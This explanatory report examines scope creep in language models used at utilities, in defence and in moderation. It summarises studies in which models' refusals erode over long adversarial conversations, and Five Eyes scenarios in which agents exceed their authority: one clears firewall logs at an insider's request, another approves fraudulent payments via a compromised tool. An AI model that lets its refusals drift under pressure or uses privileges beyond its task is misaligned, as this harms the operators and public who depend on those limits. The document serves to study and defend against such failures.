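# Scope creep in language models deployed for critical infrastructure, intelligence analysis and content moderation

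## The three settings and the limits that operators rely on

Scope creep in a deployed language model is the gradual expansion of what the model says, what it can access and what people use it for, beyond what someone approved. The term comes from project management, and writers on AI have not agreed on a single meaning. Scope creep matters most where mistakes have wide consequences, as in critical infrastructure such as power, water and telephone networks, intelligence analysis, and content moderation. Organisations in all three fields now use language models under limits.

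A large language model is a program that continues text by computing which words are most likely to come next. Puscas's *Large Language Models and International Security* gives the example of a sentence that begins "United Nations is an", which a model will most probably complete with "international organization". A model connected to tools, such as a database or the controls of a network, becomes an agent, which can act as well as answer.

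Three parties share responsibility for any deployment. The developer is the company that trains the model, such as Google or OpenAI. The operator is the agency, utility or platform that runs the model for its own work and is responsible for how it is used. The user is the person who types to the model or gives it tasks. Each party controls some of the limits on the model and cannot easily see the limits that the others control.

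### What the models do in each setting

At an infrastructure operator, agents watch equipment, diagnose faults and sometimes repair them. Deutsche Telekom, the German telephone company, has run a system of this kind called the RAN Guardian since November 2025. It uses Google's Gemini models to look after the radio access network, the antennas and base stations that connect phones. Deutsche Telekom's *AI agents for mobile network* (2025) describes a chain of agents. One searches public sources such as social media for coming events and estimates how many people will attend. Another checks whether the nearby antennas can carry the traffic and recommends measures if they can't. The last carries out the measures by reallocating capacity or adjusting configurations, and documents what it did.

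The agent mostly monitors the network. During the Carnival season of February 2026, by Deutsche Telekom's count, it covered about 130 large events served by 611 mobile sites and adjusted five of those sites. The company is now taking the agent to the Czech Republic and Croatia, and it has built a successor, MINDR, that also covers the transport and core parts of the network. TelecomTV's *DT, Google Cloud expand agentic AI collaboration with MINDR* (2026) reported that the company had tested MINDR and planned to deploy it later in the year. According to Tomás (2026), in *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation*, the company's aim by October was an increasingly autonomous network in which humans would still approve critical changes. This expansion is not in itself scope creep, because the operator chose and announced it. It would become scope creep if the agents'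 reach went beyond what the company's own engineers had approved.

Analysts use models to search large numbers of reports and summarise what they find. Intelligence agencies publish little about their systems, so the nearest well-described case comes from US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo for the American armed forces. During the war with Iran in 2026, its data scientists built about 33 small applications in two weeks. One collected incoming State Department cables and summarised those likely to affect the command's work, for instance because a country had restricted overflights. Another condensed the previous 24 hours of aircraft and cargo movements into a briefing in about 15 seconds, a job that had taken four or five people hours. These figures rest on one official's interview with the trade outlet DefenseScoop, as The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps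 in Iran war, official says* points out, and nobody has checked them independently. The cable tool also selects which cables to summarise, so a reader of the summary doesn't see the ones it left out.

In content moderation, a platform gives the model a post and the platform's written rules, and the model identifies which rule the post breaks, if any, and often gives a reason. Other software then removes the post, labels it, leaves it alone or sends it to a human moderator. Meta announced in January 2025 that it had started using language models for a second opinion on some posts before acting against them. Older automated moderation relied on classifiers, programs that learn one category from thousands of labelled examples, so adding a category required new labelling and training. With a language model, the platform can change what counts as a violation by editing a paragraph of its rules.

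GenAI.mil, the platform through which the US defence department (now styled the Department of War) offers commercial models to its staff, best illustrates the scale of use. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Gemini. ChatGPT and Grok, the model of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, joined it at the end of August 2026, when the department counted 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*. The newest figure, from Graham (2026) in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, is more than 2 million in a single week. Officials have variously counted people who ever logged in, people in a given week and people "every day", so the figures aren't directly comparable, but AI use in the department has clearly grown since December 2025, when its chief technology officer, Emil Michael,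 said it had 80,000 users.

Most of the work on the platform is routine and unclassified. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) lists summarizing policy documents and drafting contracting material, internal reports and compliance checklists. Staff also build their own agents. A Pentagon official said in April that they had made 100,000 in two weeks (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*, 2026), and the department's digital and AI office, the CDAO, has since put the number in the hundreds of thousands. According to Edwards's *Cameron Stanley* (2026), the department also plans to extend the platform to higher classification levels.

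### Six limits between a model and harm

Operators in all three settings rely on much the same limits. These limits differ in how hard they are to bypass and in who would know if one changed.

After a model has learned to continue text, its developer trains it further to behave in certain ways, such as refusing dangerous requests. In the method that Puscas describes, people rank the model's answers, a second model learns to predict those rankings, and the developer uses those predictions to train the first model to give answers that people prefer. This training can make the model more likely to refuse a dangerous request, but it doesn't give the model a list of forbidden requests to look up. The model can therefore refuse a request in one wording and answer it in another, and its refusals can weaken during a conversation even though nobody has changed the system.

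A filter is a separate program that reads the model's inputs or outputs and can block them, so it still works when the model's own tendency fails. But it can catch only the kinds of harm it was built to detect. A filter that screens for weapons instructions or abuse will pass a table of pump times, because nothing in the table looks harmful.

The system prompt is the operator's standing instruction, placed before the user's messages. It might tell the model to answer only from the manuals and send other questions to the control room. The model takes it in as text, like the rest of the conversation, so the instruction influences the answer but doesn't guarantee that the model will comply. Some operators therefore also restrict the material the model can draw on. The US Army's chatbot for recruiters, Staff Sgt. Star, uses a curated store of approved procedures, according to MeriTalk's *Army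 AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. On platforms where staff build their own agents, many people write these instructions rather than a small team. Such an agent usually consists of standing instructions with some documents or tools attached, so 100,000 agents would have roughly 100,000 sets of instructions.

Privileges are rights to read, change or run something in a computer system, and software other than the model enforces them. An agent without the right to write to a scheduling program cannot change a schedule, whatever text it produces. Privileges are therefore the firmest of the six limits, provided the operator follows the rule of least privilege and grants only what the task needs. The Five Eyes governments also ask for this in their May 2026 guidance on agents.

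A usage policy or contract binds people and organisations, and nothing in the machinery enforces it. It can also be much wider than the description of the product. OpenAI's list of tasks for GenAI.mil is a list of office work, but the same announcement has the safeguards "supporting all lawful uses", a far larger territory. A term of that kind has an odd property: the permitted uses can change when the law changes, or when the government's lawyers read it differently, without anybody touching the contract. (Anthropic's refusal to drop two restrictions on military use set off its dispute with the Pentagon in 2026.)

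The last limit is human review, in which a person checks an output or action before it takes effect. Emerson (2026), which makes control systems for power and water plants, sells agents that recommend actions while the plant's staff remain in command. Deutsche Telekom keeps people in charge of critical changes, which leaves open who decides that a change is critical. Unlike the other limits, review can stop happening while its records still look complete, because a log shows that a supervisor clicked "approve" but not whether she read the proposal.

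| Limit | Who sets it | Who can change it | Does a change leave a record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | The developer, in training | The developer; the operator too, if it may train the model further | A new version number, seldom a list of which refusals shifted |
| Filters | The developer, the cloud host or the operator | Whoever administers the filter | In a settings log, if someone keeps one |
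| System prompt | The operator | Anyone with editing rights | Only if the operator saves old versions |
| Privileges | The operator's system administrators | The same people, or a supplier through its default settings | Usually, in the log of the access system |
| Usage policy or contract | The developer alone, or both parties | The same parties; under a lawful-use term, also lawmakers and courts | Yes for the text, though contracts are often secret; no for a new reading of it |
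| Human review | The operator, in a written procedure | The operator, and reviewers themselves by habit | Yes for the procedure, no for the habit |

Even where records exist, they sit in different places and somebody has to put them together. One expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. This is one person's judgement, not a survey finding. If it is even roughly right, the last column of the table describes what a careful operator could have, and many operators have less.

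### Four forms of scope creep, in one water utility

An invented example shows how the limits fail. A water utility buys an assistant to answer its engineers' questions about equipment manuals. The approval covers only this use, and the system prompt tells the assistant to refer questions about live operation to the control room.

Scope creep in conversation occurs when a model comes to say things over the course of one exchange that it would have declined to say at the start. For example, an engineer on a night shift asks how many times an hour a pump may start, how long it should rest between starts, which of two pumps wears faster, and then which he should run first. Forty messages in, the assistant has written a pumping schedule for the night. If he had asked for one at the start, it would have referred him to the control room. Fortunately, the effect usually ends with the exchange. When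 a colleague opens a new conversation the next morning and asks for a schedule, the assistant gives him the control room's telephone number instead.

The engineer likes the schedule but complains that he has to type in the tank levels by hand, so the IT department gives the assistant a read-only feed of them. A month later the department adds the maintenance log. Then it connects the scheduling program so that the assistant can see which pumps are due to run. The supplier's connector comes with a single account that can both read and write, and nobody has a week to build a second one with fewer permissions. The assistant can therefore change schedules, although nobody at the utility wanted it to. This is scope creep in access, which means that the model can reach or change more than its approved task needs.

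Now a manager notices that electricity is cheaper after midnight, and she starts using the assistant to plan pumping around the tariff. The model and its privileges are the same, but the approval did not cover this use, which makes it scope creep in purpose. When the utility assessed the risks, the worst case it considered was a wrong answer about a gasket. It did not consider what would happen if a fire broke out on a night when the assistant had planned for low tanks.

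A utility buys an assistant to explain manuals and later uses it to plan pumping. At first the duty operator checks each plan against the tank levels, which takes him a quarter of an hour. After two months without an error, he takes two minutes. Then the utility, short of staff, lets a plan take effect after ten minutes unless somebody objects. On most nights nobody is looking, so the assistant is running the pumps. Scope creep in the review process means that the human check continues formally but no longer decides anything.

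None of the filters triggered. Refusals didn't help either after the first night, because the model had no reason to decline a planning task from its operator. The contract with the developer may well have allowed all of it.

### Why nobody notices

Each change in the story was small and had a reason, but people compared it with the state just before it instead of with what the utility had approved. Let s₀ be what the utility approved and sₖ the state after the k-th change. Whoever judges that change looks at the distance from sₖ₋₁ to sₖ and objects if it is larger than some tolerance t. Ten changes that each fall just short of t will all pass, and if they point the same way, the system ends up almost 10t from s₀. Checking sₖ against s₀ with the same tolerance would have stopped the process at the second or third change. The utility's director would have said no if asked at the outset whether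 the assistant may run the pumps, but nobody ever asked her that directly.

Operators sometimes withdraw a privilege or narrow a use, which partly cancels earlier expansions, but most of the pressure is toward expansion. Staff who find a tool useful ask for more of it, and hardly anyone asks for access to be removed. Management can add to the pressure. The official who announced the 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil said approvingly that staff were "pressurized to use it", at a time when the department had fewer people and a war to deal with. A period without errors also encourages expansion, because people take it as evidence for the next step when it is evidence only about the current one. For example, two months of good schedules under a careful reviewer are weak evidence of how good the schedules would be without review.

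Different people also take different steps. In the utility, an engineer, an IT administrator, a manager and a duty operator each made a change they could see was modest. The danger came from combining write access, which is tolerable while a person checks every plan, with a light check, which is tolerable while the assistant can only advise.

Scope can grow even when a system combines only data it is permitted to use. Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom, quoted by MeriTalk, imagines a military logistics system with legitimate access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployments. A user asks which units will have readiness problems in the next 60 days, and the system answers with an assessment of vulnerabilities that no single document contained. Lee sells security products and the case is hypothetical, but the reasoning holds. Checking each data source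 separately would find nothing wrong.

All of this assumes a clear approval to compare later uses with, and it is doubtful that GenAI.mil had one. In a talk reported by DefenseScoop (2026), Michael recalled that before the platform existed, staff didn't know where to go for AI or what they could use it for, and "the rules were unclear, so we just blew through that". He was talking about getting a useful tool to people quickly, and he plainly succeeded at that, but someone still has to write the rules down and check later uses against them. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports a finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that the Pentagon's office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts for that mission as of February 2026. Officials told the auditors that they were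 unlikely to fill the rest while the office was being reorganised.

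## How safe behaviour holds up over long conversations

Scope creep in conversation, which led the water utility's assistant to write a pumping schedule, is the easiest form to study in a laboratory because an experiment needs only a model, some requests and a way to score the replies. Most experiments use a hostile user seeking a harmful answer. A tired engineer is a milder case, so the failure rates in these experiments do not predict how often a model will fail with him.

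### Why a later reply can differ from the first

For each reply, the software gives a language model the whole conversation again, including the system prompt and the model's own earlier replies. The model has no separate record of its refusals. Its first reply depends on the system prompt and one message, while its fortieth also depends on 78 further messages, half of which the model wrote. The model can therefore answer the same question differently at these two points.

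Much safety training and testing uses single requests. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, suggest three reasons this may not be enough. A partial answer stays in the conversation and can make a fuller one more likely. Models also tend to accommodate a position that the user keeps returning to, and they use information scattered through a long text unevenly. Their experiments cannot show which of these effects matters most.

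Declining to answer may be particularly hard to sustain. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) describes medical dialogues in which a user kept making wrong suggestions. Larger models mostly kept a correct answer but often gave up a correct decision not to answer. Such a decision isn't quite the same as refusing a harmful request, but in both cases the user doesn't get what he wanted and can ask again.

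OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". But long conversations don't always make models more permissive. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), which used simulated child users, replies got worse mainly because the models gave more generic refusals and less emotional support, and harmful content did not generally increase.

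### Fifty-one replies under pressure

Most tests of longer conversations stop after three to ten turns, but a study that Salmani and Lewis published in September 2026 used much longer ones. They tested three open-weight models, and a second copy of each model played a persistent user with a harmful aim. The user sought either medical advice that should come from a professional or information about building weapons. Meta's classifier Llama Guard 4 labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

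For short conversations, they had both sides produce two alternatives at every step, which gave 2,048 complete paths per run, and did ten runs for each model and aim. For long conversations, they followed 2,500 single paths for each model and aim. Depth counts the messages of both sides, so depth 11 is the sixth reply and depth 101 is the fifty-first. The table gives the share of replies that the classifier labelled safe.

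| Model | Aim | First reply | Sixth reply | Fifty-first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (Meta) | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (Meta) | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B (Google) | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B (Google) | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

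The safe share fell mostly early in the conversation, by 39 to 57 percentage points between the first and sixth replies and by only another 16 to 23 over the next 45. The first column is the least certain because each row in the short experiment has only 20 opening replies, two from each of ten runs. But sampling error from a sample that small could not produce a fall to 15%.

Salmani and Lewis also ran the classifier on the attacking model's messages, to check whether the assistant's replies became less safe simply because the attacker pushed harder over time. The share of these messages labelled safe generally rose, and after depth 30 to 40 it stayed near or above half, while the assistant's replies kept getting less safe. If only the latest message mattered, milder messages should have brought safer replies. The result suggests that the accumulated conversation matters, but doesn't prove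 it, because the classifier can label a message safe even when it still serves the attacker's original aim.

The percentages also differ slightly from what an operator would want to know, which is how often a model gets through 51 replies without a failure. The last column shows how often the fifty-first reply is safe. The conversations continued after the first unsafe reply, so that column includes many in which the model had given way long before. Because the study covers only two aims and three fairly small models, it shows that such a decline can happen but not how common it is, as Salmani and Lewis acknowledge.

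### Evidence against a steady decline

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, March 2026) reported a different pattern for three commercial models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Owiredu-Ashley trained a separate model as the attacker and gave it five harmful objectives to pursue against each of the three for up to ten rounds. The three commercial models also served as judges, scoring each reply from 1 (a flat refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A conversation counted as a failure when the median score reached 4.

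Four of the 15 conversations failed, three in the first round and one in the second. In the other 11, the scores varied a little at first and then settled at 1 or 2 by the later rounds. Owiredu-Ashley calls this lack of gradual erosion "a notable null result".

The result rests on only one conversation for each pairing of model and objective. The attacker was also unreliable. It refused to attack in three rounds, all against Gemini, and in earlier 30-round trials it drifted from its instructions after about 15 rounds and began thanking the other model for its insights. Tests with such an attacker can't show whether a model would keep resisting for 50 replies. Owiredu-Ashley also ended each conversation at its first failure, so the calm later rounds include only pairings that had not yet failed.

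The two studies can therefore both be right. Commercial models may stay safe for ten rounds while smaller downloadable ones fail by the sixth reply, and a model that has complied once may behave differently from one that never has. Operators can catch most failures with a good single-message test if those failures appear immediately, but not if they build up over a conversation.

### Specialised models, and what they suggest about defence

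Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JMedEthicBench*, tested many more models over much shorter conversations. They wrote harmful requests in Japanese based on 67 Japan Medical Association guidelines, turned them into three-turn conversations, and tested 22 models on 2,345 of these. Two automated judges scored every reply from 1 to 10, with 10 the safest. The median score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third.

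The fall in scores is weaker evidence of erosion than it appears, because it combines the effect of longer conversations with that of harder questions. The conversations often open with a harmless question and become openly harmful only later, so a high first score may show only that the model answered a harmless question harmlessly. The differences between models are more informative, since all of them faced the same questions. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed above 9 throughout and GPT-5 stayed between 8 and 9, while several models specialised in medicine were below 4 by the third turn.

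Two of those medical models can be compared directly with the general models their developer trained further to make them. The smaller general model, Qwen3-8B, averaged 5.60, and the medical model made from it averaged 4.50. For the larger pair, the scores were 6.40 and 4.85. Liu and colleagues suggest that the medical training may have overwritten some of the earlier safety training. All six medical models did even worse in English, so the use of Japanese doesn't explain their low scores.

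Developers also adapt models for defence, and sometimes they deliberately reduce refusals. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* describes models that "refuse less when engaging with classified information". Customers have good reason to want this, because a model is no use to an analyst if it won't answer questions about a document she is cleared to read. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test built around military rules, even the model that refused most often declined only 1.7% of the questions, but refusals tended to concentrate in high-consequence matters such as rules of engagement and the handling of detainees.

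The medical results are a reason to test defence models over whole conversations, but they aren't enough to predict how those models will do. Nobody set out to make the medical models refuse less, whereas Anthropic made a specific change to its own model and says the changed model went through the same safety testing as its other models. None of these three studies included a defence model. It would help to repeat for defence the comparison Liu and colleagues made for medicine, giving the general and the adapted model the same conversations. But the scoring rules would have to change, because a judge that follows civilian rules would count many legitimate military answers as failures.

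### How far to trust an automated judge

All these percentages depend on programs that decide whether a reply is safe. Salmani and Lewis had hundreds of thousands of replies to label, so they used one classifier with no human check. Its unsafe categories include any reply that contains "specialized financial, medical, or legal advice", according to Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*. A correct and careful answer about a dose could therefore count as unsafe. This may help explain why the medical rows in the table are lower than the weapons rows, but the weapons rows also fall steeply.

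In Meta's in-house test on English text, the classifier caught 69% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones, according to figures republished by NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also distributes the classifier. At those rates, it would label at most 69% of replies unsafe, even if all of them were. But it labelled 85% of Gemma's last replies on the medical aim unsafe. Those rates therefore can't have held in the long conversations, and the classifier's error rate there is unknown.

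Using several judges is better than using one mainly because it shows where they disagree. Owiredu-Ashley's three judges agreed on all four failures and disagreed mostly over whether a refusal was flat or polite, which hardly matters to an operator. But each judge saw only the latest reply, so it would miss an answer that becomes harmful in combination with earlier ones, as the pumping schedule did.

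Audits against human labels have found that LLM judges can both overcount and undercount safety failures. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 outputs that models had produced under attack and that one judge had flagged as harmful. Other judges did only slightly better than chance at telling which of these were harmful, and they often overstated the number of failures. Because people labelled only flagged outputs, the audit can't show how much harm the judges missed. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), two GPT models recorded far fewer safety events than human raters did. One of the largest gaps was for irreversible actions, which is worrying for anyone who runs agents.

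Other comparisons are more encouraging. In *DailySafe* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 matched the manual safety verdict on 269 of 300 multi-turn conversations, after people rechecked the disagreements. Three judges in *Lost in Delusion* (2026) also agreed well with human annotators about conversations with distressed or deluded users. Judges' reliability seems to depend a good deal on the kind of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges are better at recognising explicit violence than bad advice in regulated fields such as finance. An unauthorised operating instruction at a utility looks much more like bad advice than explicit violence, so judges may be more likely to miss it.

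Averaging removes many of these errors. The scores from the two judges Liu and colleagues used had a correlation of only 0.64 on single replies but 0.98 when averaged for each model. Automated judges can therefore be good enough to compare two models, or two versions of the same model, but still be a poor basis for cutting off a particular conversation.

### From the risk per reply to the risk per conversation

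Suppose that every reply has the same chance h of being a failure and that the replies are independent of one another. The chance that n replies all pass is then (1 − h)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − h)^n.

A model that responds safely to 99.5% of single messages, an invented figure, would have a 4.9% chance of failing at least once over 10 turns and a 39.4% chance over 100, if the risk is the same on every turn and independent of earlier turns.

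Real replies are not independent, because each one becomes part of the input for the next. In *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) provide data for trying out the formula. They gave eight models the same 500 three-turn conversations, with the user's messages fixed in advance. In each conversation, the user starts by saying that he intends to treat a serious illness himself. Their judge, which agreed with physicians on 94.3% of replies, found unsafe guidance in 26.4% of first replies, 63.0% of second replies and 53.1% of third replies. At least one reply was unsafe in 71.6% of the conversations.

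With the first-turn rate, the formula predicts 60%, which is too low because the risk rose after that turn. Treating the three actual rates as independent gives 87%, which is too high because failures cluster in the same conversations. Of the 2,521 conversations that were unsafe on the second turn, only 495 had a safe reply on the third.

The remedy is to let the risk change. If hₜ is the chance of a first failure at turn t, given that none has happened before, the chance of at least one failure in n turns is

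1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ),

and this holds whether or not the turns are independent. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies the same idea to wrong answers. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) estimates the curve with a standard tool of medical statistics, which counts at each turn how many conversations are still free of failure and how many fail there.

Small changes in hₜ, the risk of failure at turn t, have large effects. If it starts at 0.5% and rises by 0.01 percentage points per turn, the chance of a failure within 100 turns is 63%, compared with 39% if it stays constant. If the risk falls over time, a formula that assumes constant risk overstates the chance of failure. In Owiredu-Ashley's experiment, three of 15 conversations failed in the first round. At a constant risk of 20% per round, 89% would have failed within ten rounds, but 27% did.

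Risk also differs between users. If nine conversations in ten never come near a limit, and every reply in the tenth carries a 5% risk of failure, the average risk is still 0.5% per reply, but only about 10% of 100-turn conversations will contain a failure. However the risks depend on one another, the chance of at least one failure can't exceed their sum, which is 50% for 100 turns at 0.5% each. *TRACE* (2026) applies this bound to long interactions.

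Whether the formula overstates or understates the share of conversations that fail depends on how the operator measured h. A rate measured on opening messages will be too low for long conversations with a persistent user if the risk grows as the conversation goes on, as it did in TAF-MED. A rate averaged over all replies in all conversations will usually make the formula overstate the share, because a few conversations contain most of the failures.

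### What an operator can do, and what it costs

The simplest measure is to limit the length of a session, but this reduces total risk only where the risk per reply grows with length. If the risk per reply is constant, ten sessions of ten turns carry the same total risk as one session of a hundred, 39.4%. In the example of slowly rising risk, starting afresh every ten turns lowers the total from 63% to 42%. The limit would also have to be tight, since most of the decline that Salmani and Lewis measured had happened by the sixth reply. Short sessions also make users repeat explanations, and an analyst halfway through a long comparison of reports may lose track of it.

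A new session also has to start without the earlier messages in the model's context. If the user pastes in a summary of the old conversation, some of the drift may return. But a completely clean start also removes warning signs. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request can look harmless until it is read alongside what the same user wrote in another conversation. The company therefore has a model write short safety notes, which it keeps for a limited time and uses only where there is a serious concern. In its internal tests on conversations about harm to others, safe responses across separate conversations improved by 52%, but it did not publish the baseline rates. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes. An intelligence agency would also have to decide who may read a note based on classified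 material.

Instead of restarting a long conversation, an operator can repeat the rules from time to time. *SafeMT* (2025) tried something similar with models that handle both text and images. Harmful responses became more frequent as dialogues got longer, and reminders of the safety policy helped. Repeating the rules requires little beyond processing the extra text, but the model may not follow them.

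Monitoring whole conversations can detect harm that a filter on single messages misses. In *PsychoPass* (2026), Llama Guard 4 did no better than chance at recognising hostile conversations without the final turns, which usually contain the openly harmful content. A monitor that tracked how the conversation developed could detect a signal within the first two or three turns. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) recommends such monitoring for hateful picture stories in which no single image reveals the intent. This monitoring requires the full session record, so an operator that wants it must store its users' conversations, or let the developer do so, and protect them.

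Someone must also decide what happens when the monitor flags a reply. *AERIC* (2026) warns that stopping the model automatically can leave the user with a confusing half-answer or an unnecessary refusal. In a control room at night, that may itself be a hazard. Sending the conversation to a human reviewer is safer but requires staff. If five in every thousand replies are unsafe and the monitor has the accuracy Meta published for Llama Guard 4, it will flag about 113 replies per thousand. Three or four of those will be real failures, and the monitor will miss one or two others. After a long run of false alarms, a reviewer will probably read the remaining flagged replies faster.

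## Critical infrastructure: agents that gain more access than their task needs

Scope creep in access lasts longer than scope creep in conversation. Conversational drift usually ends when the user closes the conversation, but a privilege remains until somebody removes it, and an intruder can use it as easily as a tired engineer can. For a utility, scope creep in access is also more dangerous, because the model can change accounts and equipment as well as give bad advice.

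*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, joint guidance from the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom), sorts the risks into five groups: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability (Edwards, *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*, 1 May 2026). Privileges come first because the agencies consider that they directly determine how much risk an agent can introduce. The scenarios in the guidance are useful for understanding how experienced defenders think an agent could go wrong, but they are invented and come without figures on how often such failures happen, so operators can't use them to estimate likelihood.

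### What the agencies mean by "scope creep"

The agencies use the term "privilege compromise" for any case in which an agent "gains more access rights than necessary for its function". The causes they list include a configuration mistake, an overly broad entitlement and an unintentionally inherited role, none of which requires an attacker. The water utility's assistant met this definition from the day it received write access.

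They use "scope creep" for permissions that an organisation grants too broadly, often while it is still designing the system. Their examples include a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings instead of only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. These permissions are too broad from the start and may never change, whereas the utility's assistant gained its permissions one at a time.

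An agent can have privileges that the organisation never approved, or approved privileges that its task doesn't need, and an operator needs a different check for each. Unapproved privileges have accumulated since the approval, and an audit that compares today's settings with the approved ones will find them. Approved privileges that the task doesn't need were excessive from the start, and the same audit will miss them because they match the approval. The agencies recommend both regular audits for drift and least privilege. Least privilege takes more work, because somebody first has to establish which privileges the task needs, and that set shrinks whenever part of the task ends.

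### The procurement agent

In the longest of the agencies' privilege scenarios, an organisation deploys an agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to the financial systems, email and contract files, and evaluates these permissions once, at deployment.

Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and act on it without checking. A malicious actor then compromises a low-risk tool in the procurement agent's workflow and can use the agent's privileges to modify contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert. Because the agent performs these actions under its own trusted identity, the audit logs look legitimate, which delays discovery.

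Suppose the tool was a currency converter. Whoever rated it low-risk was right about what it could do by itself, which was almost nothing. But the danger came from what other components did with its output. Write P(x) for the privileges of a component x, and draw an arrow from x to y whenever y acts on what x sends without checking it. Someone who controls x can then bring about, at most, everything in

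R(x) = P(x) ∪ the union of P(y) for every y that the arrows lead to from x.

This is an upper bound because an agent may decline a request or a filter may block it. For the converter, P(x) is almost empty, while R(x) contains payments, contracts, email and whatever the agents further along can do.

An administrator who reviews permissions sees each component's permissions (P), but the organisation's exposure is the components' reach (R), which can grow while every P stays the same. This happened when the other agents came to rely on the procurement agent. The reach of every component upstream increased, but a permission audit would not have found the change because nobody had granted a new privilege.

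The logs have a similar gap. An entry recording that the procurement agent approved a payment and had the right to do so would be accurate, but it would not show where the request came from. An auditor searching for unauthorised access will find none, because the access was authorised and only the purpose was wrong.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that uses a right it holds on behalf of someone who lacks that right. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners apply the label to the procurement agent. They list another scenario under behaviour risks without using the label, but it shows the pattern more clearly because it involves no break-in.

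An organisation's agent has broad write access across the file system so that it can install security patches on company devices. An insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks the agent to install a patch and, in the same request, to clear the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions cover both actions and the system doesn't check whether the insider's do.

Narrower privileges would have prevented this loss, since a patching agent doesn't need to delete logs. But they wouldn't remove the confusion. Suppose the insider asks the agent to patch the billing server at noon on payday. Patching requires a restart, so the agent must keep the right to restart the server, and the insider can still cause an interruption that he had no authority to order.

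The system would block both the log deletion and the noon restart if it performed an action only when the agent and the person asking both had the right to it, or in symbols, only when the action was in P(agent) ∩ P(requester).

The rule is harder to apply to a language model than to an ordinary program. The model receives the user's request, the documents it has opened and the results from its tools as one body of text, so it can mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction. The agencies warn that tools connected in both directions can send arbitrary instructions back to the model. The comparison of rights therefore has to happen outside the model, in software that can identify who opened the session. Agents that run on a schedule have no requester, so the operator must decide whose authority each run carries. If the operator does not decide, the run will usually use the agent's own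 rights, which brings back the confused deputy problem.

### What each control would have stopped

Six of the controls that the agencies recommend bear directly on the procurement agent.

Least privilege applies to the first step. The agent had to read contracts, but it probably didn't have to alter signed ones or open every mailbox. Without those rights, it could not have modified contracts for the attacker. It could still have approved payments, because that was its job. The agencies advise limiting each right to the exact resources, operations and times that the task needs, so the organisation could have restricted the agent to approving payments to existing suppliers at the prices already in their contracts. An attacker might then still have caused a genuine supplier to be paid too early, but that would have been less serious than theft.

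The second control is to check identity and authorisation again at each action. The agencies give the example of a customer support agent that relies on stored approvals instead. After an attacker takes over its scheduling component, the agent can still call sensitive account functions that should have required a new check every time. In the procurement case, checking whether the agent may approve payments would not have stopped the fraud, however often the system repeated the check, because the agent had that permission. Checking whether someone with authority over the budget had requested the payment would have stopped it.

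With separate identities, each agent has its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a register, and the system rejects any agent or key not in the register. This stops an outsider from posing as the procurement agent, but it would not have stopped the payments, because the real agent made them. If the tool and the agents had each signed what they sent and the log had kept the whole chain, an investigator could afterwards have traced a payment back to a message from the converter. Without the chain, the log would still have shown only the procurement agent.

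Short-lived credentials expire when the job is done. If the agent pays suppliers in two half-hour batches a day, a permanent key works for all 24 hours, while keys issued for each batch work for a total of one. This greatly limits a thief who takes a key and comes back later, but many use it sooner. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* cites research by Elastic, which sells security software, in which attackers used stolen credentials on average eight minutes after the first infection. The attacker in the procurement scenario didn't need to steal a key because he worked through the agent. With short-lived credentials, the agent would have obtained a new key for each batch and used it for him, so he would have been confined to those two half-hours but not stopped.

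Separate environments would have kept the attacker from moving directly from the converter to the finance system. They could not have closed the route he used, because the converter has to send its results to the agent to be useful. They would have helped more with the agents further along if the organisation had put these in separate domains and validated what crossed the boundaries. The agencies recommend running agents in enclaves with no write access to logs. In such an enclave, the insider's request to the patching agent would have failed however the agent interpreted it.

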